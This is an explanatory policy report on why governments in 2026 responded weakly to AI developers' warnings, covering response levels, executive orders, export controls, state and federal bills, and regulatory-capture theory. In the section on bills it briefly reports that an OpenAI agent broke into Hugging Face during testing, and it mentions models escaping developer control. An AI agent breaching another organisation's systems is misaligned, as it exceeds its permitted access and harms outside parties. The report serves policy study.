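# Why governments may respond weakly to AI developers' warnings: subsidies, regulatory capture and the record of other technologies

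## What counts as a warning and what counts as a weak response

Most companies resist limits on their business, but some of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now ask for them, and say in public that their own products could cause a catastrophe. On November 30, 2026, leaders of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic published such appeals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar appeal eleven weeks earlier, and Axios, in *AI leaders beg* (2026), summed up what the United States had done in the meantime as "no new laws, no real enforcement". The puzzle is why a government would restrain an industry less than the industry's own leaders say they want.

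A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. It adds Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The frontier moves as models improve, so a law needs a more stable definition. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, any company that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetical operations would count as a frontier developer, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*.

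The leaders of these companies warn of several harms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, the loss of human control over AI systems, and serious economic disruption. The November appeals focus more on recursive self-improvement, which *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (Business Standard) describes as AI systems helping to build more capable successors, potentially with less human involvement. Self-improvement is a concern mainly because it makes the other harms harder to prevent, since researchers get less time to examine each model before the next one arrives.

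In this report, a developer warning is a public statement by a frontier developer, its leaders or its staff that the technology they build could cause grave harm. Some of these warnings are easier to check than others. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) carries the names of Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company itself, so the company stands behind it. Employees' warnings mostly reach the public through reporters. Axios reported that many people at the two companies think the strongest models now in internal use are too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones, but outsiders cannot tell how many hold these views or what they have seen. Scientists outside the companies issue similar warnings, but these are not developer warnings and are less puzzling, because outside scientists aren't expected to defend an AI company's sales.

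A warning is also different from a request. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was mainly making a mild request when, on the same day, he endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI and offered to help governments "get this balance right".

### Six levels of response

A scale from 0 to 5 sorts government responses by how much the state can make a company do.

- Level 0 is no response. Congress was still there in early December 2026, as far as statutes go. Members had bills and drafts in circulation, some with sponsors from both parties, but the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.
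- Level 1 is a voluntary pledge. On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes a single page in which the companies promise safety policies, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations.
- Level 2 is a duty to disclose. California has one in its law SB 53, for which Anthropic wrote a compliance framework. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic keeps a separate safety policy alongside it, one document for the law and another "for real".
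- Level 3 is a duty to be tested by outsiders. Independent audits of large developers, which the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act propose, would be an example.
- Level 4 is official power to stop a release or a training run. The US Commerce Department exercised such a power in June 2026, when it applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and so took them away from the public.
- Level 5 is a general limit or ban. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

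Each level rates a single measure, not a whole country. In the second half of 2026, the United States would have rated 0 based on Congress, 1 based on the White House accord, 2 based on California and 4 based on the Commerce Department. A new national law can even weaken the overall response if it preempts, or overrides, state laws. For example, a national duty to disclose could override a stricter state duty to submit to tests. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a redraft of the FRONTIER Act that would avoid this by overriding only less stringent state laws.

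### Where the power comes from

The levels do not cover a measure's legal basis, which needs a second scale, running from published law to official discretion. A statute is at one end. Companies can read the standard, courts can apply it, and a new president cannot drop it alone. An executive order is also public, but the next president can revoke it. Further along, officials use an old power for a purpose its drafters never considered. At the far end, they make private requests or follow unpublished rules.

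American policy on pre-release review, which means government examination of a model before the public can use it, moved most of the way from voluntary assessment to government control of releases in a few months. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported that President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. OpenAI then held back the general launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded that Anthropic had not been a special case. The administration reportedly finalized a framework for such reviews in August. Officials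 had still not released it in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered.

This is level 4 by force alone, with about as much power over a release as Amodei wants Congress to create. But it differs from a law in ways that matter for preventing a catastrophe. A company can't build a model to meet a standard it can't read. The Institute for Law & AI objects to the use of legally questionable authorities, designed for other purposes, with no due process for the company affected. Officials can also apply a discretionary power to one firm and spare its competitor. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over an unrelated contract dispute, so outsiders had no good way to tell whether the action against Mythos was a safety decision or a reprisal. The Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to the administration,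 emphasizes this danger, though it concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Discretionary action can be faster than legislation. The Commerce Department acted within days, while Congress had passed nothing by December. Informal measures can also gain force over time. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments such as the September accord may come to shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A measure with a weak legal basis may therefore still have an effect, but that effect depends on who holds office and what they want.

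### Weak compared with what?

Calling a response weak means comparing it with something, and people who argue about AI policy do not all use the same comparison.

The most obvious way to judge a response is to compare it with what the warners asked for, but requests differ between warners and tend to grow over time. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a regime in which the evaluator could not block a model's deployment. Eight days later Anthropic proposed one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), calls this a "sharply different answer" to the same question. Amodei's requests grew between 2025, when he argued for a national transparency standard (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*), and November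 2026, when he wanted the government to be able to halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). A federal disclosure law would have roughly satisfied the earlier request but would fall two levels short of the later one. A government that refused to ban AI would not be rejecting Anthropic's advice, because Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

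Measuring a response against the size of the claimed harm is a much harsher test. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. If officials accepted that number, it is hard to see how a page of voluntary promises could be proportionate. But the number is one man's judgement, and it is unclear what assumptions lie behind it. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. If the danger is one in four without good rules, that is a strong argument for having them, but if it would stay that high even with good rules, that is an argument for not building the technology, which is not his position.

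A third comparison is with what states did about other hazards at a similar stage. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), contrasts AI with cars, which federal researchers crash-test before publishing the results and setting national standards. The small Commerce Department division that assesses AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has stopped publishing its research. This looks weak beside today's car regulation, but the two technologies are at different stages. The federal agency that runs the crash tests dates from 1970, when Americans had been driving for some seventy years.

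Whether the 30-day review in the June order counts as a weak response depends on the standard used. Anthropic had asked for a government that could say no, and an invitation to share models early is weak by comparison. It is weaker still given a one-in-four chance of disaster. But it came three and a half years after ChatGPT, which is remarkably early by the precedent of cars, so someone with that history in mind could reasonably call it adequate. (New medicines would lead to a different verdict, since a manufacturer today cannot sell one without prior approval.) None of the three standards is the correct one. People who claim that governments have responded weakly should therefore state which standard they are using, and quite a few don't.

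### Five explanations for the gap

Three terms come up repeatedly in the attempts to explain why governments do less than the warners ask.

Industrial policy is government action meant to build up a chosen industry through money, tax relief, land, permits, purchases or trade rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, finds that industrial policies for AI often accompany weak regulation.

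A subsidy is public support for a firm. It includes cash, tax exemptions, and cheap land, power or credit, so a government can subsidize an AI company without paying it.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Firms may do this by blocking rules or by seeking rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The presidential adviser David Sacks accuses Amodei of the latter.

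Regulatory capture is usually the first explanation people give for a weak response. On this account, firms shape the rules in their favor, and officials would have done more without their efforts. Capture doesn't easily explain weak responses to companies that publicly ask for regulation. Anyone who defends this explanation has to show either that the same companies work against strict rules in private or that other parts of the industry block those rules.

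Officials may instead doubt the companies giving the warning. When the warnings grew louder in September 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that many people were asking what the companies had to gain. Such doubt can arise without lobbying. If it is the main obstacle, evidence from a source with nothing to sell should shift policy, but the same evidence would change little if the main obstacle were regulatory capture.

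Officials may also hold back, even though they believe the warning, because the state has its own stake in the industry's growth. The preamble to the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits the administration with "tremendous technological growth and economic investment in AI". Unlike capture, this explanation does not require the companies to ask for leniency, because a government that counts on this investment already has a reason to go easy on them.

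Competition with rival states would discourage action even by a government with no money at stake and no doubts about the danger. Its officials could think the technology hazardous and still fear that restraint at home would give China the lead. In that case, an agreement binding both countries would remove much of the obstacle, but it would not change the minds of officials who disbelieve the warnings.

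The last explanation is timing. Legislatures often act after a highly visible disaster, and the catastrophes that AI developers describe have not happened. If this explanation is right, a grave and public accident should quickly bring a much stronger response, even if the same groups are still lobbying and competing.

These causes can operate together, often within one person. According to the Associated Press, Trump regards the industry as critical for global competition and as an engine of the American stock market, so his view combines international rivalry with economic interest. Alternatively, officials may have weighed the warnings and concluded that stricter rules would do more harm than good. In that case the response is small, but whether it is weak depends on whether they judged correctly.

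## What AI developers asked for and what governments did, 2023 to 2026

The first prominent request went further than most of the later ones. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to grant and revoke licenses for AI systems above a certain level of capability. This would have been a level 4 response backed by a statute. Two weeks later, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

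The companies got a level 1 response two months later, when seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts, and share information about the risks. President Biden moved to level 2 in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and to hand over the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials no power to stop a release.

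President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, and the AGORA database of AI laws now lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). In July 2025 the new administration published its AI Action Plan, which the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes as a roadmap for keeping the United States in the lead. Three executive orders came with it, covering the ideological neutrality of the models that agencies buy, faster construction of data centers, and AI exports. The plan supported more work on evaluating AI systems, as a paper from the House Science Committee (2026) notes, but it imposed no duties on developers.

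### A voluntary review and a compulsory shutdown

Federal policy changed course in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic said its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that by early June the company had given access only to selected partners, such as banks and large technology firms, and was adding another 150 organizations. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which brought back a form of government review seventeen months after he scrapped Biden's.

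The review period shrank before Trump signed the order. A draft that Politico published in May gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says that some industry officials wanted 14 days. The final order allows up to 30. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites a consultant's account that Trump had planned to sign the version with the longer review but held off after the industry objected.

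The order, as the White House issued it, covers much less than the developers had warned about. It requires the National Security Agency (NSA) and other departments to build a classified test of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director then decides whether a model is strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The government gets such a model before the developer's other trusted partners, who get it before the public, so the review comes earlier than the phrase "pre-release" suggests. But the order contains nothing about biological weapons, loss of control or AI systems that build their successors, so even perfect implementation would address only one of the dangers on Amodei's list.

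The measure is also voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised it. As written, it is therefore a level 1 measure in a public executive order.

The government soon acted much more forcefully. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) reports that the export-control order kept Anthropic's frontier models offline for nineteen days. Customers learned without warning that officials could shut off a supplier they relied on, and had no published criteria for judging when it would return. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then spent two weeks in a restricted release. By August, roughly 100 organizations were on the government's approved list, and nobody outside knew how they had got onto it. De Mooy finds no legal basis for the review process, only government pressure and the companies' probable judgment that resisting would hurt them more than complying.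 OpenAI had just seen its main rival's models taken offline, which probably made that judgment easy.

The order gave officials 60 days to design the review framework. When the deadline came at the start of August, the White House said it would keep the framework secret. De Mooy thinks it is reasonable to review powerful models before release, but she objects to the procedure. She points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware, where the government has long published the thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified, so companies could work out their obligations without learning any secrets. For AI, she wants officials to state publicly which capabilities trigger a review, so that a developer can predict before a training run ends whether its model will need one. She also proposes a fixed time limit for reviews, after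 which the company could release the model unless officials named a legal power to hold it back. Developers would get written reasons and could appeal.

The restricted release of GPT-5.6 shows why the time limit matters. A thirty-day limit is weak if nobody has defined when it starts, what justifies an extension or what happens at the end. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would matter to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models by agreement with their developers.

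That same June, Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block or reverse deployments that failed government tests. The government did block deployment of Anthropic's models, but without any published test that they had failed.

### From "Pacing the Frontier" to the White House accord

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office presents one bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as a direct response. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department division that assesses models, track how far AI systems can research and develop new AI models by themselves. The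 bill would let officials monitor this research but would not provide the means to slow it, which the signers wanted. Monitoring is a sensible place to start, since controlling the pace of research requires measuring it, but the bill has not become law.

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI all agreed with Amodei's September essay, according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), from the Florida public radio station WLRN. Trump replied on September 14, asking when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" and calling the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and the House had one week left before it adjourned for the elections. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to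 Sit on its Hands* (2026), however, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, singled out the essay's idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law that would make every company accept them.

Fifteen days after the "hoax" post, Trump signed the White House accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. He calls it "morally binding", and the Associated Press reports that he has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. The accord addresses the developers' request for outside scrutiny, but none of the policies, reviews, audits and evaluations it promises limits how fast a company may develop AI. Such limits were the main point of Amodei's essay.

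To follow up the accord, Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, a wider set of dangers than the June order covered. By the White House's own account, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Its leaders had warned companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, although Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to notify anyone.

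On December 3 the promises were given deadlines. Each company is to have its own safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, according to the broadcaster CNA. The companies are also to announce by then how they will monitor their models' alignment, partly to ensure that the models do not get into other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls should be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

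The dates are an improvement because missing a deadline would now be public and embarrassing for a company. But CNA doesn't mention a penalty for missing one or say what an auditor must do after finding something alarming. This is still level 1, though more specific than it was in September.

### Two requests from Anthropic in one month

The December dates came three days after Amodei had asked for much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, from a progressive news site, lists what his second essay proposed:

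- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent safety tests, with government authority to block models that officials judge unsafe;
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with "employee-like access";
- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to develop its successor;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further.

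Amodei would make all of this compulsory. He wrote that Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The external auditors in the accord loosely match the third item, but the rest has no counterpart in anything the White House agreed with the companies.

Yet Anthropic's other request that month was much milder. Early in November reporters learned of a draft federal bill that the company had shared privately with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular outside reviews. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than \$1 billion in damage, or of death or serious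 injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. The bill would also override some state laws.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill dismayed several people who favor strict rules. thezvi argues in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that it was weaker on enforcement than a compromise bill already before Congress, though he wrote before reading the full text. He quotes a more sympathetic reader, Charlie Bullock, who thinks there is a respectable reason to want a weak shutdown power: a president who disliked one AI company could abuse a strong one. The worry wasn't hypothetical, because Anthropic had spent nineteen days under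 an order that its defenders could describe as this kind of abuse.

An official who wanted to give Anthropic what it asked for in November would therefore have had to choose between two different requests. The draft bill requires the government to go through a judge before it can force a shutdown. The essay, at least in outline, gives the government much more room to act before any harm is close. This doesn't excuse three years without a federal statute, but how far the government's response fell short depends a good deal on which request it is compared with.

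### Three bills in Congress

Congress worked on AI legislation in 2026 but passed none of it. Eleven bills from a bipartisan AI package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety provisions for the most powerful models were in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. The bills' provisions became stronger during the delay.

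Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organizations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a level 4 power, but officials could use it only in an emergency. The original bill would also have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In November Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules. Her revision would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, Lau and colleagues report. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

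Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3 (press release, via Targeted News Service), would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and says it would in effect turn the administration's informal practice into law. The bill is also the closest proposal in Congress to what Altman asked for in 2023.

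Hashim and colleagues, who write for the AI newsletter Transformer, judge the third bill, the SAFE AI Act, to be the strongest. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on November 19, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the bill would create civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger protections.

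The bills differ most in who does the testing and when. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organizations to check the companies. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test a model before its developer uses it internally, as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters a great deal for self-improvement, because a model can help build its successor without ever leaving the company, and a license that applies only at release would not cover that use. SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to forbid fully automated AI research. Of the three bills, SAFE is the closest to Amodei's November essay.

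The bill's emergency power would begin almost immediately, but its weakness is that most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in the spring of 2027, those measures would start in the autumn of 2028.

In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to \$20 million a day. The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. But it might not have applied to that breach, because it covers only systems that a developer offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The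 breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

None of these bills will be easy to pass. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI, but did not include the harms that developers warn of. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but predicts that divided government will make its scope and timing uncertain. After the November elections the Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to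 override a veto. A strong bill therefore needs either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans.

### The states

States have passed AI laws that Congress hasn't. The Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) describes California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, as the first American bill to deal specifically with extreme risks from frontier models. The bill would have made developers liable for critical harms their models caused and required them to build in a way to shut the models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

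A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the earlier bill's transparency requirements without its liability provisions. Large developers must publish documents on how they follow good safety practice, and they have a channel for reporting severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (TechBriefly, 2025). The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties for violations. It took effect in January 2026.

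New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, which is close to level 4. The version that became law is functionally the same as California's, according to NPR Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois went one level higher, to level 3, with SB 315, which the state Senate passed by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for it. The bill requires developers with more than \$500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and have outside auditors check that they do. The annual audits begin in 2028, according to the lawyer Tam in *United States*. But checking whether a company followed its own framework doesn't necessarily test whether its model is safe. A coalition of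 start-ups called the audits an "expensive requirement", though few start-ups are likely to meet the revenue threshold. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, complained that many of the requirements were modest for a technology of this scale.

Of the U.S. responses, the state laws most closely match what developers requested. Amodei asked for a transparency standard in 2025, and California adopted one that year. But the states were responding to the requests of 2025, and Illinois's first audits will begin more than a year after the requests of November 2026.

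### Europe, Britain, China and the United Nations

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already contains a level 4 power. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, which the Act presumes to carry systemic risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and call on the company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. In December 2026 these powers were four months old, so there was little record to judge them by.

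In the same summer the EU postponed another part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay is a retreat for people whom an algorithm rejects for a job or a loan. It has less bearing on the developers' warnings, because the postponed duties mainly concern what an AI system is used for, and the rules on powerful models stayed on schedule.

Britain, by contrast, has strong technical capacity but no law. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years after taking office, the Labour government had still not passed such a law. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the companies' permission, which puts Britain at level 1 in law, even though the institute's evaluators may learn more about a model than a regulator that only reads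 paperwork.

Since August 2023, companies in China have needed a security assessment and a registration before offering many public chatbots. Officials can therefore hold back a release under published rules, which is level 4. But those rules mostly concern content, including political content. Newer rules, in force since July 2026, cover AI services that imitate human interaction. A government can thus have great power over AI companies and use it for purposes that have little to do with preventing catastrophe.

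Altman and Amodei also made their case to the UN Security Council in a September 2026 briefing. The briefing was not binding, so any international limit would have to come from the governments they briefed.

### Fast orders and slow laws

Each American request below stands beside the official act nearest to it in time, which wasn't always a reply to it.

| Request or warning | Official act | Level | Legal basis |
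|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023: Altman asks for a licensing agency; company heads sign the extinction statement | Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | 1 | Public pledge |
| The same | Biden's Executive Order 14110, October 2023; revoked January 2025 | 2, then 0 | Executive order using a 1950 statute |
| 2025: Amodei asks for a national transparency standard | California's SB 53, September 2025; no federal law | 2 in California, 0 in Congress | State statute |
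| Spring 2026: Anthropic says Mythos is too powerful for public release | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | 1 | Executive order |
| May 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic testify for SB 315 | Illinois requires annual audits from 2028 | 3 | State statute |
| June 2026: Anthropic asks for a government that can block unsafe deployments | Nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's models; restricted release of GPT-5.6 | 4 | Old export-control power; informal request |
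| July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier* | Monitoring bill, not passed | 0 | None yet |
| September 2026: Amodei asks for a slower pace | White House accord, with dates added in December | 1 | Signed pledge |
| November 2026: Amodei asks for compulsory tests, a power to block and limits on self-improvement | SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, not passed | 0 | None yet |

The only two level 4 entries were discretionary actions that officials justified on national security grounds. Both came within weeks of the June order, whereas Congress has not passed a statute in the more than three and a half years since Altman's testimony. The American government may respond more strongly through security agencies than through legislation.

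That is roughly right, but the evidence for the first half is thin: two short episodes in one summer. Both concerned the availability of finished models, and neither stopped a training run. In September the same administration used its discretion to produce only a one-page pledge. One possible reason for the difference is that a model that can break into computers is a familiar kind of security problem, whereas Trump had dismissed the danger of an AI takeover outright. If so, officials use their discretion forcefully only against dangers they already believe in, though two episodes and a pledge aren't enough to establish that.

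The second half, about slow lawmaking, is better supported, and it applies well beyond Washington. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on powerful models until August 2026. California was quicker, taking nineteen months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53, but only by giving up the strongest provisions. Schiff says that Congress also failed on social media, even though companies in that industry were not warning of human extinction. The delay alone is therefore poor evidence that legislators have rejected the AI developers' warnings, since they might have been just as slow if they believed them.

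Once passed, laws last longer than executive orders. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after Biden left office, while California's SB 53 has so far survived Trump's executive order discouraging states from regulating AI.

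## Regulatory capture: what it is and how far AI policy shows it

Large technology companies were asking Washington to override state AI laws months before President Trump signed his order against those laws. Regulatory capture is therefore an obvious explanation for the order, and perhaps for the weak federal response as a whole, though an industry can get a policy it wants without having caused it. Identifying capture requires a theory of how firms come to steer governments and a standard for deciding when they have done so.

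### Why a few firms can outweigh the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies \$1 billion in total and bring 300 million citizens benefits worth \$2 billion. Each company would lose \$100 million, while each citizen would gain less than \$7. The companies will hire lobbyists to fight the rule, but few citizens will write even one letter to support it, since those who do nothing still benefit if others succeed. Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to technology law in *Law Proofing the Future* and expects the largest companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

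Olson's argument only partly applies to AI. If the developers are right about the danger, each citizen has much more than \$7 at stake, so small stakes can't explain why the public is passive. The other half of the argument still holds: one person's letter barely changes the risk, and everyone benefits from a safer world whether or not they wrote a letter.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler treated regulation as something an industry acquires. A government can do things for firms that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors or hampering a rival product. Politicians need votes and campaign money, and an organized industry can supply both. Stigler therefore expected most regulation of an industry to be "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson).

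One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. If these interests set the rules, limits should have been higher where farmers had many trucks and where railroads carried freight over long distances and had little to fear from trucks. Stigler found both patterns. He also found higher limits in states with better roads, as would be expected if legislatures only wanted to protect their roads, so the public interest may have shaped the limits too.

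Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), corrected the impression that the industry gets everything it wants. In his model a politician sets a price, $p$, to maximize political support, $M$. Support falls when the price rises, because voters resent it, and grows with the industry's profit, $\pi$, because the industry rewards its friends. The politician's best price satisfies

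$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial M}{\partial \pi}\,\frac{d\pi}{dp} = 0$$

The first term is negative, so the second must be positive, which means profit would still grow if the price rose slightly. The politician therefore sets a price below the one the industry would choose. Applied to AI safety, the model implies that rules will be stricter than the companies would like but weaker than most voters would like, and that they will tighten when voters start paying attention.

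*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) adds hidden information to the theory of capture. In its model, a legislature pays a firm to do a job but doesn't know the firm's costs. If the costs are low, the firm can claim they are high and keep the difference. An agency sometimes learns the truth and can tell the legislature or keep quiet. The firm would offer anything up to that difference for the agency's silence, in money or the prospect of a job. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for its reports, or by offering the firm less generous terms so that it gains less from the agency's silence. An AI safety agency could face the same temptation if it learned that an AI model was more dangerous than the public knew. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss are skeptical of such models. They point out that Laffont and Tirole's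 later book did not test the theory on real cases, and they think the theory has limited bearing on the kinds of capture that matter most for policy.

### Influence through facts and through admiration

Firms can also sway officials without offering them anything. In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for companies sending an agency so much technical material that only other well-funded participants can keep up. Officials can also have too little information, when a company holds facts that they need and can't get elsewhere. Too little information looks like the more serious problem for AI, because only the developers have full access to their unreleased models and the federal division that tests those models has a small budget.

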